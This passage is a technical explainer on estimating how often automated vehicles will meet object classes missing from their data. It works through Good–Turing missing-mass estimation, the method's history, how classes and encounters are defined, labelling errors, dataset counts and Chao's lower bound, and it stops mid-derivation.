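# Estimating how often automated vehicles will meet object classes missing from their data

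## What the probability of an unseen class is and why it matters for driving

The probability of an unseen class is the chance that the next object a vehicle meets belongs to a type that is not in the data collected so far. Statisticians call this the missing mass. They have studied it since the 1940s, mostly for animal species and words, and can estimate it with a simple count from the existing data. The same problem arises in automated driving because developers build a vehicle's perception system (the software that turns camera images and laser scans into a description of the surroundings) from examples of a limited number of object types, and the vehicle will eventually meet an object of another type.

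Driving datasets label few classes of object. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) compares its own dataset with 18 others and reports between 8 and 38 classes for each. A "closed-set" detector can only report classes from its list, and *Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) describes most deployed detectors as being of this kind. When fallen cargo lies ahead, such a detector may confidently report it as one of the classes it knows or miss it altogether, according to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025). For example, *Detecting What Matters* (2025) describes a system that mistakes a heavy metal object in the lane for a piece of trash. Missing the object is no better, because the planning software then has no detected object to brake for or steer around. Zhang and colleagues note that deployed vehicles often rely on redundant sensors and on cautious responses such as an emergency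 stop.

Yan and colleagues also tested current methods by training six models on 19 known classes and running them on scenes that contained ladders, office chairs, shopping carts and other objects outside those classes. To score a model on unknown objects, they divided the number of laser points it correctly marked as unknown by the number that either were unknown or were marked as unknown. The best method scored 1.07%. False alarms probably account for much of the shortfall, because the team set each method's threshold to catch 95% of the unknown points in a validation set. The team also placed some of the objects on or beside the road on purpose, so the dataset doesn't show how often vehicles would meet them in ordinary driving.

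A safety argument needs an estimate of how often a vehicle will meet unforeseen objects, because the harm they cause depends on that frequency as well as on how the vehicle reacts. Without this estimate, a developer can show that the vehicle handles every class on a long list but cannot assess the risk from classes not on it, which the safety standard ISO 21448 requires developers to address. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) points out that statisticians and language researchers have extensively studied how to estimate unseen events, but few people in machine learning have connected this work to the risk of deploying a system.

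### Twenty encounters

A class is a type of object that the analyst treats as one kind. Most published driving applications of these statistics use types of traffic scenario as classes, such as another car cutting in, but the definitions are the same. An encounter is one meeting between a vehicle and one physical object, however many camera frames the object appears in. Suppose a test vehicle logs loose objects on the roadway, and the log holds these 20 invented encounters, numbered in the order they happened.

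| Class | Encounter numbers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Cardboard box | 1, 3, 6, 10, 13, 18 | 6 |
| Traffic cone | 2, 5, 11, 16 | 4 |
| Plastic bag | 4, 9, 15 | 3 |
| Tyre fragment | 7, 12 | 2 |
| Wooden pallet | 8, 19 | 2 |
| Ladder | 14 | 1 |
| Shopping cart | 17 | 1 |
| Mattress | 20 | 1 |

The catalogue is the list of classes that occur in the data, and here it has eight. The ladder, the shopping cart and the mattress are singletons, meaning classes met exactly once. The frequency counts are the numbers of classes met once, twice and so on: f1 = 3, f2 = 2, f3 = 1, f4 = 1, f5 = 0 and f6 = 1. They sum to 8, the size of the catalogue. Multiplying each count by the number of times its classes were met and adding the results (3×1 + 2×2 + 1×3 + 1×4 + 1×6) gives 20, the number of encounters, which statisticians write as n.

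Richness is the total number of classes that exist, seen and unseen. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, write it as the number of observed classes plus f0, the number of classes met zero times. f0 can't be counted from a log, so estimating richness means estimating f0 from the number of classes met once (f1), twice (f2) and so on.

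Suppose the eight classes in the catalogue account for 90% of all encounters on these roads, and four more classes exist: dead deer (4%), sofas (3%), canoes (2%) and hay bales (1%). Richness is then 12, and the missing mass is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.10. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (Favaro and Naulet, 2023) gives the general definition: each class j has a probability p_j, and the missing mass is the sum of p_j over the classes whose count in the sample is zero. A developer who has only the log must estimate that sum. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of singletons by n, which here gives 3/20 = 0.15, somewhat above the true 0.10.

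The missing mass depends on which encounters the log happens to contain, as well as on the roads. If mattresses make up 3% of encounters, and encounter 20 had been a deer instead of a mattress, the missing mass would have been 0.09 instead of 0.10. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, therefore treats it as a random quantity. As long as the roads stay the same, the missing mass cannot rise as the log grows, and a deer at encounter 21 would lower it from 0.10 to 0.06.

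A class can be in the catalogue but missing from the list that a perception system has learned. The shopping cart in the table is an example for any system with the 19 classes of DriveOSS. A developer can count such objects in the log without special statistics. The missing mass covers only what nobody has recorded, so it will usually be smaller than the share of encounters for which the system has no label. *Blind-Spot Mass* proposes a wider measure that also includes anything that occurs in the data fewer times than some threshold, on the view that reliable performance needs a minimum number of examples. A ladder met once would count as a blind spot under that measure, although it is no longer an unseen class.

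### How many, how much, and how many next

People who ask what a dataset lacks may want to know how many classes are missing, their combined probability, or how many new ones the next stretch of driving will reveal. In the invented example, four classes are missing, their combined probability is 10%, and the next 20 encounters will reveal about one and a half of them on average.

That last figure is the sum of each class's chance of appearing at least once in 20 encounters. The chance that no deer appears is 0.96^20, or 0.44, so the chance of at least one is 0.56. The same calculation gives 0.46 for sofas, 0.33 for canoes and 0.18 for hay bales, and the four chances add up to 1.53. The vehicle should expect two encounters with these classes over the same stretch (10% of 20), which is more than 1.53 because the two encounters can be with the same class.

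The answers can point in opposite directions. Compare two roads for which a developer already has some data:

| | Road A | Road B |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen classes | 1,000 | 2 |
| Probability of each | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Missing mass | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| New classes expected in the next 1,000 encounters | 1 | 2 |
| New classes expected in the next 1,000,000 encounters | 632 | 2 |

Road A has 500 times as many unseen classes as road B, yet a vehicle on road A meets something outside the catalogue only once in 1,000 encounters, compared with once in 25 on road B. Road B is plausible for a small dataset, because two classes that each make up 2% of encounters have a 44% chance of both being absent from a log of 20 encounters. Which road is forecast to produce more new classes depends on how far ahead one looks.

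Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, relates the three quantities by the size of a return expedition. Predicting how many new species the expedition will find becomes the missing-mass problem when it collects a single specimen, and the problem of estimating richness when it never ends. Eriksson thinks people confuse the finite forecast with richness in particular, and gives the example that the number of bugs in software differs from the number that will surface in a given period.

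For driving, the missing mass is more practical than richness because classes too rare to matter hardly affect it. If road A had another million classes, each with a probability of one in a trillion, richness would grow about a thousandfold while the missing mass would rise by only 0.000001, and no realistic amount of driving would show whether the extra classes were there. Biologists have had this problem with real data. When many rare species remain undetected, even the best methods can give only a lower bound on total richness, according to *Constructing a lower-bound estimate of the global number of insect species*. The missing mass makes sense even if the number of classes is unlimited. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) describes the problem of a zoologist on an island with possibly infinitely many species, who has to estimate only the probability that the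 next animal is of a new species.

The missing mass weighs classes only by frequency. A windblown bag and a boulder count the same if they are equally common, so estimating risk also requires information about the harm each class could cause.

### From butterflies to Enigma

The forecasting question came first, in the early 1940s, when the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet returned to Britain from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) retells the story. Fisher, Corbet and Williams published the counts in *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals* (1943). Corbet had 620 species, including 118 with one specimen each and 74 with two. The statisticians I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin later published a formula that gives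 an answer of about 75 new species.

The estimate of the missing mass grew out of work at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where Alan Turing led the attack on the German navy's Enigma cipher machine. Zabell (2023) describes the statistical problem in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*. German operators chose a group of three letters from a book and enciphered it with one of nine tables, and the codebreakers wanted to know which table was in use that day. Because operators did not choose groups at random, the codebreakers could undo the encipherment with each table and see which results looked like popular choices. To do this, they needed a probability for each of the 17,576 possible groups, but their sample was too small for most groups to appear often. Turing's idea was that the frequency counts of the whole sample help show how probable any one rare group is.

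Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, developed the method and published it with Turing's permission. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, writes about animals throughout and gives literary vocabulary, accident proneness and chess openings as other uses. He credits Turing with the central formula and derives from it the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species. He mostly declines to estimate how many species remain unseen. The paper contains nothing about Enigma, and according to Zabell, Good made the connection public only in 2000.

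### The starting assumption

Good (1979) recalls in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* that Turing reasoned with an urn. For driving, the urn holds a ball for every possible encounter, coloured by class. Each encounter is a draw, after which the ball is returned and the urn shaken. This model assumes that draws are independent, so meeting a ladder now does not change the chance of meeting one next time. It also assumes that the distribution is fixed, so the mix of colours stays the same throughout data collection and the later driving for which the developer wants the estimate. The analyst need not assume anything about the mix itself, such as how many classes exist or how quickly their probabilities fall from the common to the rare, which is much of the method's appeal.

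Real data rarely behave exactly like this. Corbet, who collected butterflies, warned that in temperate climates the results from one part of the year usually do not apply to other seasons. Driving data gathered only in summer, or in only one city, have the same limitation. Corbet also stopped taking every specimen of a common species once he had 24 of them. This did not affect his count of 118 singletons, but it made his total number of specimens smaller than a random sample would have held, so dividing 118 by that total would overstate the missing mass. The estimate for a fleet would be too high for the same reason if it saved unusual objects but discarded further examples of common ones, such as traffic cones.

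Independence can fail even when the roads never change. Butterflies of one species cluster, as do species that like the same surroundings, so Eriksson considers it far more plausible that catches from different days are independent than that individual specimens are. He extends many of his results to such grouped data, provided the size of the groups is limited. He shows why a limit is necessary with the example of animals that all live in a single cave. An expedition finds either every species or none, and earlier expeditions don't help predict which. Traffic data can be grouped in a similar but milder way. If a removal van shed five different household items in front of the test vehicle, the log would gain five singletons from one event, and the estimate would more than double, from 3/20 to 8/25. Treating whole drives as the independent units would be closer to the truth.

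## Deciding what counts as a class and as an encounter

The missing mass is undefined until someone decides which objects belong to the same class. Suppose a test vehicle has logged 199 encounters with objects on or beside the road, and the 200th is a mobility scooter with a rain canopy, a clear plastic tent that encloses the rider. The log already contains one mobility scooter without a canopy and three other singletons: a horse, a wheelbarrow and a fallen road sign. The analyst could group both scooters with dozens of cars and vans as vehicles, put the two in a "mobility scooter" class, or give the one with the canopy its own class.

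| Class of the canopied scooter | Singletons before | Singletons after | Good–Turing estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 3 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Mobility scooter | 4 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Its own class | 4 | 5 | 2.5% |

One encounter can therefore raise the number of singletons, lower it or leave it unchanged. The true missing mass also depends on how the classes are defined. If "vehicle" is a single class, a combine harvester counts as seen because the log contains cars. Extreme definitions give correct but useless figures. If all objects belong to one class, the missing mass is zero after the first encounter. If every physical object has its own class, the missing mass is 100% for as long as the vehicle keeps meeting new objects.

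Splitting classes can never lower the missing mass, because if a whole class is absent from the log, so is every part of it. Splitting can't lower the number of singletons either, because a class with one encounter still produces one singleton, and a class with several may produce new ones. Anyone who wants a reassuring figure can get one by merging classes, so analysts should fix the rules for defining classes before anyone looks at the counts.

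### What should set the grain

For driving, a sensible test of whether two objects belong to different classes is whether the vehicle should behave differently around them. *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for detecting unusual objects, explains that a vehicle needs to know what an object is to judge whether it can collide with the object, whether the object might suddenly move, and whether part of the road is impassable. By this test, a cardboard box and a concrete block of the same size belong to different classes. The canopied scooter belongs with other mobility scooters because they are all slow, carry a fragile rider and may leave the pavement for the road.

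*nuReasoning* (2026) uses a similar test to select rare driving clips. It prompts a vision-language model to rate a clip highly only if something unusual made the vehicle brake, wait, reroute or otherwise clearly change its behavior. Clips with noteworthy conditions that did not affect what the vehicle did score 3 or 4 out of 10. This works for choosing clips, but classes are better defined by what the vehicle should have done, because a driver who overlooked a hazard would not have reacted to it.

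A test based on behaviour leaves out how objects look to the sensors. A canopy on a mobility scooter hides the rider's outline, so a detector that recognises ordinary mobility scooters might miss it. Xia and colleagues include motorcycles with rain covers in their benchmark, along with open manhole covers and tangled wires. Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024) note in *UNCOVER* that overlooking an unknown object can be worse than mistaking it for a known road user, since a vehicle that makes the second error may still plan much the same manoeuvre as if it had recognised the object.

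Classes based on what is hard for a detector to recognise would change with every software update, and counts from different years would not be comparable. A developer can avoid this by defining classes by the behaviour they require of the vehicle, recording canopies and covers as attributes, and calculating the missing mass both with and without the attributes.

The rules must also allow for classes that nobody has listed. Many datasets have a catch-all class instead. The robotaxi company Waymo includes "Other Vehicle" and "Undefined" among its labels. Schmarje and colleagues describe the "dynamic" class in Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes, as covering movable bins, buggies, bags, wheelchairs and animals. Once a log contains one object in a catch-all class, every later object that fits it counts as already seen, however unusual. Annotators would have to describe each of these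 objects and sort them into specific classes before the log could be used for an estimate.

Detailed rules still leave doubtful cases. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), a collection of rare objects from 11 driving datasets, defines 90 classes with written guidelines but has no class called "mobility scooter". Under its guidelines, wheelchairs usually have four wheels, are designed for people who cannot walk and sometimes have a motor, so one annotator might label a mobility scooter as a wheelchair and another might not.

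### Corner cases and edge cases

Driving researchers write about corner cases and edge cases more often than unseen classes. In engineering, an edge case usually means an extreme of one operating condition, such as very heavy rain, and a corner case means several extremes at once, such as heavy rain at night with a worn tyre. Driving researchers often ignore this distinction and define corner cases in several ways.

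*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) requires a corner case to involve an unpredictable, relevant object or class in a relevant location. Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, use the term for data that are infrequent or represent a critical situation. Their scheme ranges from dead pixels in a camera to events that unfold over time, and puts unknown objects on an "object level". One of their examples, a pedestrian in a costume, would count as an ordinary pedestrian if classes were defined by how the vehicle must behave around them.

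*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of unusual road objects, counts an object as a corner case if it blocks or is about to block the vehicle's path and is either outside the common classes or an unusual example of one. A corner case in this sense need not be rare or previously unseen. Most of those in CODA are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, which are fairly common and often appear in large numbers.

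Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) give the definition closest to the missing mass in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. They call an observation a corner case if its probability under the training data is close to zero, so it stops being one when enough similar examples are added to the data. They object to lists of examples that people find difficult. One such list treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the automated systems sold by BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. Their definition also covers unfamiliar weather and sensor faults. Because it applies to single observations, it doesn't give the frequency of future surprises.

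### What finer classes did in Blind-Spot Mass

*Blind-Spot Mass* measures the effect of grain on real data. Its measure, B_n(τ), is the total probability of the states (its word for classes) that occur fewer than τ times in n samples. Setting τ to 1 gives the missing mass. In the main data, each sample is a few seconds of readings from motion sensors worn during activities such as walking and climbing stairs.

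One public dataset supplied 1,533 five-second windows from two people. Dividing them by activity alone gives 14 states. Adding six ranges of chest tilt raises the number of observed states to 44, and adding three levels of movement intensity raises it to 78. The estimated blind-spot mass grows as the division gets finer, even though the recordings stay the same.

The number of states limits the share of windows that can fall in rare ones. A state that occurs fewer than five times contains at most four windows, so 14 such states could hold at most 56 windows (4%), and 78 could hold at most 312 (20%). The paper's headline figure of about 95% comes from a still finer division of another dataset, which has 1,674 windows. For 95% of those windows to fall in states with four or fewer examples, the division must have produced at least about 400 states.

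*Blind-Spot Mass* gets the same figure, 94.9%, for 275 hospital admissions grouped by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. About 261 of the admissions had codes that occurred fewer than five times, so at most two codes occurred five or more times. The paper presents the match as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning in use. The evidence is weak, because the sensor figure depends on how wide the ranges of tilt and movement are, and 275 admissions are few for a long list of diagnoses.

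The paper introduces the Good–Turing estimator but calculates its results from sample proportions, so a state that makes up 2% of the windows gets a probability of 2%, and states that never occurred get zero. At τ = 1 this method always gives a blind-spot mass of zero. The 95% is therefore the share of collected samples that belong to thinly covered states, with no allowance for unseen ones. None of the data come from driving, so the figure can't be applied to roads.

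The paper also splits a model's overall accuracy into its accuracy on well-covered states and its accuracy on the rest. For example, if the blind-spot mass were 20%, a model that is right 98% of the time on well-covered states and 60% of the time elsewhere would be right 90.4% of the time overall. This split is always valid, but it doesn't show that accuracy is lower on rare states, or what τ should be. At τ = 150, which the paper uses for one example, even a type of fall with 122 recorded windows counts as a blind spot.

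Counting windows is also a poor substitute for counting encounters. In the public dataset, a new window starts every 2.5 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their data, and one three-minute walk produces 71 windows.

### One object, one encounter

Camera frames cause the same problem in driving. Waymo has released a dataset with 1.2 million object frames from 31,000 separate vehicles and pedestrians, or about 39 frames for each. Suppose each of the 20 loose objects in the invented log of boxes, cones and ladders had appeared in 39 frames. An analyst who counted frames would have 780 observations and no singletons, and would estimate the missing mass at zero instead of 15%.

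To avoid this, tracking software has to link the frames that show the same object. If it loses a ladder behind a lorry and then finds it again, the log may record two ladders, and the class no longer counts as a singleton. The same can happen when more than one camera records the ladder. Waymo gives each tracked object in its camera labels an identity number but does not match tracks between cameras, so anyone counting encounters from those labels would have to match them.

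Groups of objects also need a counting rule. If one of the four traffic cones in the invented log had been a row of 40, counting each cone would raise the number of encounters from 20 to 59 and lower the estimate from 15% to 5%, even though the extra cones provide no information about unseen classes. The rule could count a row of cones as one encounter, provided it does so for every row.

Analysts can also use trips or miles as the unit. Suppose the 20 encounters happened in order on ten 40-mile trips, two on each trip.

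| Unit | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 3 singletons / 20 encounters | 15% of encounters are with a new class |
| Trip | 3 trips with a class found on no other trip / 10 trips | 30% of trips include a new class |
| Mile | 3 singletons / 400 miles | One encounter with a new class every 133 miles |

The per-mile figure doesn't depend on how many common objects the log includes. Recording 20,000 parked cars would reduce the first figure to about 0.015% but leave the per-mile figure unchanged. An estimate per encounter is therefore meaningful only with a definition of which objects count and how close they must come. Objects that the sensors fail to register will be missing from the log whatever the definition.

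Counting by trip works better than counting by object when one event produces several new classes at once. The removal van that raised the estimate per object from 15% to 32% would raise the estimate per trip only from 30% to 36% if it appeared on an eleventh trip. Trips must be of similar length, since a longer drive has more chances to meet something new. Meeting the same abandoned sofa on two different days counts as two encounters, although repeating routes makes encounters less independent.

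### How labelling errors change the singletons

If annotators or a model can name objects freely, mistakes tend to create singletons, names that occur only once and so look exactly like rare classes. Embacher and colleagues found "Traffic cone", "Cone", "Cones" and "Construction Cone" as separate classes in the preview release of OpenAD, where a model had named the objects.

Even a low rate of labeling errors can inflate the estimate, because common objects vastly outnumber rare ones. A log of 10,000 encounters with 20 true singletons gives an estimate of 0.2%. If 2% of the labels are wrong and one in ten of those errors introduces a name found nowhere else, the log gains 20 false singletons and the estimate doubles. If 10% are wrong, the estimate rises to about 1.2%. Both error rates are realistic. Embacher and colleagues required their annotation company to be more than 98% accurate, and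 Xia and colleagues report about 90% accuracy for their best model and prompt, although people also checked the results.

A fixed list tends to remove singletons instead. An annotator who has no label for a mobility scooter must choose "motorcycle", "wheelchair" or "other", so the new class is counted under an existing label. Researchers also remove rare classes on purpose. *SalienDet* (2023), which trains detectors on the driving dataset nuScenes, merges debris with objects that people push or pull and drops the class "animal" because it has so few examples. *nuScenes* (2020) labels animals, debris and wheelchairs separately in its full annotations but marks them "void" in its detection task. These choices are reasonable for training and testing a detector, but they discard the counts needed to estimate the missing mass.

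Checking every singleton by eye takes little work because there are few of them. It removes the false ones but doesn't find rare objects hidden under common labels. To find those, reviewers have to check a large random sample of the common labels. If they check 3,000 and find no rare objects, the hidden share could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level, which is half of the 0.2% that the log was supposed to measure.

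### Unseen by the fleet or by the model

The gap between the catalogue and what the perception system has learned also changes over time. If a test vehicle meets its first canoe in June, a model trained in March will not recognize canoes until the developer retrains it and releases a new version. Xia and colleagues track a similar difference in OpenAD by marking whether each object's class occurs in the training data of each of their five source datasets.

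The share of encounters that involve classes missing from a model's training data is easy to estimate if the log was collected after training and is a fair sample of driving. If the model had been trained only on boxes, cones, bags and tyre fragments, 5 of the 20 encounters in the invented log (25%) would involve missing classes. This figure already includes classes the fleet had never encountered before, so adding the Good–Turing estimate would count them twice.

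The direct count is always zero once the developer trains the model on every class in the log, so the developer needs the singletons to estimate how often vehicles will meet classes that are still missing. The singletons have to come from the original log, because developers usually select training data to include more rare objects.

### Published counts of object types

SearchAD has the most extensive published counts of rare objects among these datasets. Embacher and colleagues had people inspect all 423,798 images and mark 513,265 objects and scenes from the 90 classes. The 30 rarest classes each appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images used for training and validation, and some in fewer than 50. The team also reports how many of the 90 classes occur in each source dataset, leaving out the test images. Five of the eleven are enough to show the pattern:

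| Source dataset | Images | Rare classes found, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| WildDash2 | 5,068 | 80 |
| Cityscapes | 24,998 | 75 |
| nuScenes | 80,314 | 56 |
| BDD100K | 100,000 | 80 |
| Mapillary Sign | 105,830 | 90 |

nuScenes has about 16 times as many images as WildDash2 but 24 fewer of the rare classes. One likely reason is that many nuScenes images show the same streets and objects moments apart. The number of images is clearly a poor guide to how much of the road's variety a dataset covers.

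These counts still can't give the missing mass. The team chose the 90 classes in advance, and all of them occur in each part of the final dataset, so no class on the list can be unseen. Anything else either goes unmarked or falls into one of five catch-alls, such as "Animal-Real-Other". The counts are also of images and marked boxes, so one tractor may be counted many times.

OpenAD has 206 classes for 6,597 unusual objects, and CODA has 34 for 5,937. Both teams picked scenes because they contained something unusual. For CODA, Li and colleagues kept only about 0.1% of the million scenes in their largest source. Dividing the number of singletons by the number of objects in such a collection would measure how varied the unusual objects are, not how often a vehicle meets a new one.

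nuScenes is less selective, but its published totals count boxes. *data card nuScenes*, a summary sheet for the dataset, lists 787 boxes for animals, 503 for people in wheelchairs and 208,240 for adult pedestrians. If each wheelchair had stayed in view for 20 annotated frames, the 503 boxes would represent only about 25 wheelchairs.

*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) merges 14 driving datasets that have text descriptions and counts words to find terms that rarely occur, such as "ship" and "geese". Several questions and answers may mention the same goose, so a word count can't be used as a count of encounters.

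None of these sources supports an estimate of the missing mass for objects on the road. An estimate would require a sample of ordinary driving in which each object counts once and annotators can add new classes. It would also require the number of classes met only once and the total number of encounters or miles. A road crew's record of cleared debris would not show how many vehicles encountered each object, because the crew collects a ladder once however many vehicles have passed it.

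### Distance instead of classes

Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, avoids classes by measuring how far a new observation lies from all earlier ones. His example is the chance that lightning will strike more than one kilometre from every recorded strike. For driving, each object could be described by a list of numbers for its size, shape and movement, and an object would be new if it differed from every logged object by more than some distance r. The missing mass is then the probability that the next object is new.

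The Good–Turing estimator carries over directly if a singleton is redefined as an object with no other logged object within distance r. The estimate is then the share of such objects in the log. On average over possible logs, it exceeds the missing mass by at most 1/n. Suppose five objects have lengths of 0.3, 0.4, 1.2, 1.9 and 2.0 metres, and distance is the difference in length. With r = 0.2 metres, only the 1.2-metre object is isolated, so the estimate is 20%. With r = 0.05 metres, all five are isolated and the estimate is 100%. With r = 1 metre, none are and the estimate is zero. The analyst still has to choose the grain, now by choosing r and the measurements that define distance.

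Maurer's results hold for any yes-or-no judgement of similarity, not only one based on a distance, as long as every object is similar to itself and the order of the two objects makes no difference. A developer could therefore judge each pair by whether the vehicle should respond to both objects in the same way. Comparing every pair among 10,000 encounters would take almost 50 million comparisons, so software would have to make most of them.

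Similarity is harder to work with than class membership because it is not transitive. A ladder and a mattress can each resemble a third object without resembling each other. Maurer uses this to show that no method works for every distribution. If roads held an enormous number of equally common objects, all more than r apart, a log of 1,000 encounters would cover hardly any of them, and the missing mass would be close to 100%. If there were also one object within r of all the others, accounting for about 0.07% of encounters, it would have an even chance of appearing in the log. If it did appear, the missing mass would drop to zero, because every object would be within r of one already seen. A log without it looks the same whether or not the object exists, so no estimator can reliably recover the average missing mass for logs of that size.

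Maurer also shows when the method works. He defines h as the size of the largest set of logged objects that all lie within r of a single point but more than r from each other. The variance of the estimate is at most 2(1 + h)/n, with h averaged over possible logs. With ordinary classes h is 1, so for a million encounters the standard deviation is at most 0.2 percentage points. If D numbers describe each object and distance is measured in a straight line, Maurer proves that h is at most 3^D. This bound is loose, since for two numbers it gives 9, while h can't exceed 5. For ten numbers it gives 59,049, which guarantees only that the standard deviation for a million encounters is at most about 34 percentage points, too weak to be useful. Descriptions based on camera images often use hundreds of numbers.

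Real data may be far from the worst case, because the objects on a road probably vary in far fewer ways than there are numbers describing them. A developer could confirm this by calculating h from the log, but Maurer knows of no efficient way to do so and thinks there probably isn't one.

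## Computing the estimate from a table of counts

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, f1/n, uses only objects in the log. Hsu briefly explains how these can provide information about objects that are not in the log. The explanation amounts to testing the log against itself.

### Leaving out one encounter at a time

We can leave out each of the 20 encounters in the invented log of loose objects on the roadway, one at a time, and check whether the object's class appears among the other 19. Encounter 1, a cardboard box, would not be new because five other boxes remain. Over all 20 rounds, the left-out object is new three times, for the ladder, the shopping cart and the mattress. A left-out object is new exactly when its class occurs nowhere else in the log, which makes the class a singleton. The share of rounds with a new object is therefore always f1/n, here 3/20 or 15%.

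Leaving out one encounter at a time compares every object with the 19 others. Counting how often a new class appeared as the log grew would instead give 8/20, or 40%, because each of the eight classes was new once. That figure is too high because it includes the first few encounters, when almost any object would have been new.

Because each round uses 19 encounters and not 20, the estimator is unbiased for a sample of n − 1. If many fleets each collected a log of n encounters on the same roads, the average of f1/n would equal the average missing mass after n − 1 encounters. A class with probability p is a singleton if it appears at exactly one of the n positions, which has probability n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1). Summing this over all classes and dividing by n gives the average of f1/n, which is the sum of p·(1 − p)^(n−1). The same class is absent from a log of n − 1 encounters with probability (1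 − p)^(n−1), and it then contributes p to the missing mass, so the average missing mass is the same sum.

For the full log, f1/n is slightly too high on average because the last encounter can only lower the missing mass. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) gives a correction that also uses f2, the number of classes met twice. With encounters as the unit, the correction multiplies f1/n by (n − 1)f1 / ((n − 1)f1 + 2f2). For the invented log, this factor is 57/61, which lowers the estimate from 15% to 14%. In a log of many thousands of encounters, the correction is usually too small to matter.

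The same reasoning gives the probability of classes already in the catalogue. If the left-out encounter is one of the two wooden pallets, the remaining log contains one pallet. The share of encounters with classes met twice, 2f2/n, therefore estimates the combined probability of the classes met once. Likewise, 3f3/n estimates the combined probability of the classes met twice. Both are cases of the general formula that Good credits to Turing.

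Good recommends smoothing the frequency counts before using the formula, because small counts fluctuate. In the invented log, no class occurs five times, so the raw formula gives a probability of zero to traffic cones, the only class met four times. Good notes that smoothing often makes little difference to the missing mass. He also warns that the results apply better when f1 is larger, and the log has only three singletons, which is very few.

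### Twelve cells around a car

*Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios* (Celin, 2019) supplies frequency counts from real driving. It is a master's thesis, supervised by de Gelder and written with TNO, a Dutch research institute that collects traffic scenarios for testing automated vehicles. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues had already recognised in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (2019) that finding out how many scenario classes a dataset lacks is the unseen species problem, but they left it for later work.

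Twenty drivers drove an instrumented car around a fixed 46 km route near Amersfoort, using adaptive cruise control about half of the time. They drove in dry weather between 8:30 am and 5 pm. The route was 55% highway, 40% rural road and 5% urban road. A lap took about 50 minutes in normal traffic.

Celin divides the road around the car into 12 cells, using three lanes and four distance bands: 7 to 15 metres ahead, 0 to 7 metres ahead, and the same two bands behind. A scene's class depends only on which cells contain another vehicle. For example, a scene with one vehicle close ahead in the same lane belongs to a different class from a scene that also has a vehicle further back on the left. Vehicles more than 15 metres away do not count, and the software stops after six vehicles, which Celin considers enough to surround the car.

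These classes are arrangements of traffic, not types of object. A van and a small car in the same cell give the same class, and a mattress lying in the lane would leave the class unchanged. The results therefore show how the calculation works on real counts, but not how often vehicles meet unfamiliar objects. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) makes a similar objection to describing traffic with a fixed set of tags, because such methods cannot detect a scenario that the tags don't cover.

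The recordings contain 23,412 scenes, which take the place of encounters, and 616 classes. Celin reports that 163 classes occurred once, 77 twice and 43 three times. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 163/23,412, or about 0.70%, so roughly one scene in 144 should show an arrangement that is not in the catalogue. Applying the general formula to the other counts gives:

| Times the class occurred | Classes | Share of scenes in the log | Estimated true share |
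|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | 0% | 0.70% |
| 1 | 163 | 0.70% | 0.66% |
| 2 | 77 | 0.66% | 0.55% |

Each estimate in the last column equals the share of the log made up by classes that occurred one more time than the classes in that row. The singletons make up 0.70% of the log but probably only 0.66% of traffic, because some of them are rarer classes that happened to appear. Dividing 0.66% by the 163 singletons gives an average probability of about 1 in 25,000 each.

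Celin assumes that the log has no recording errors and that scenes occur independently. If the radar briefly loses a vehicle, however, the log may gain a false singleton, as it does from a labelling error. Scenes a few seconds apart are also likely to show the same vehicles, and drives on one route resemble each other. Celin does not explain how the software divides a drive into scenes, so it is unclear how often one traffic situation is counted more than once. Repeated counting would remove singletons, as it does with camera frames.

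### A lower bound on the number of classes

Celin wanted to estimate richness and divide the number of observed classes by it. The thesis calculates the probability that the catalogue covers, 1 − f1/n or 99.3%, only as a step towards that. Richness is much harder to estimate than this probability, because a given missing mass could consist of a few fairly rare classes or a great many extremely rare ones.

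In the 1980s, the statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound for the number of unseen classes. Her method assumes that classes nobody has met should on average be no more common than classes met once, called singletons. In the Dutch data, the unseen classes together have a probability of about 0.70%, and the singletons have an average probability of about 1 in 25,000. It would take about 173 unseen classes to make up 0.70% if they were as common as the singletons, and more if they were rarer.

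In symbols, f1/n divided by 2f2/(n·f1) is f1²/(2f2). The exact version multiplies this by (n − 1)/n, which makes no visible difference here, so Chao's estimate of richness is 616 + 163²/(2 × 77), or about 789. For the invented log of 20 objects, the full formula gives 8 + (19/20) × 3²/(2 × 2), or about 10, compared with a true richness of 12. If f2 is zero, Chao and Colwell replace f1²/(2f2) with f1(f1 − 1)/2.

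The lower bound holds whatever the class probabilities are, at least for the average counts over many possible logs. The average of f0, the number of unseen classes, is the sum of (1 − p)^n. The averages of f1 and f2 are the sums of n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1) and ½n(n − 1)·p²·(1 − p)^(n−2). A standard result called the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

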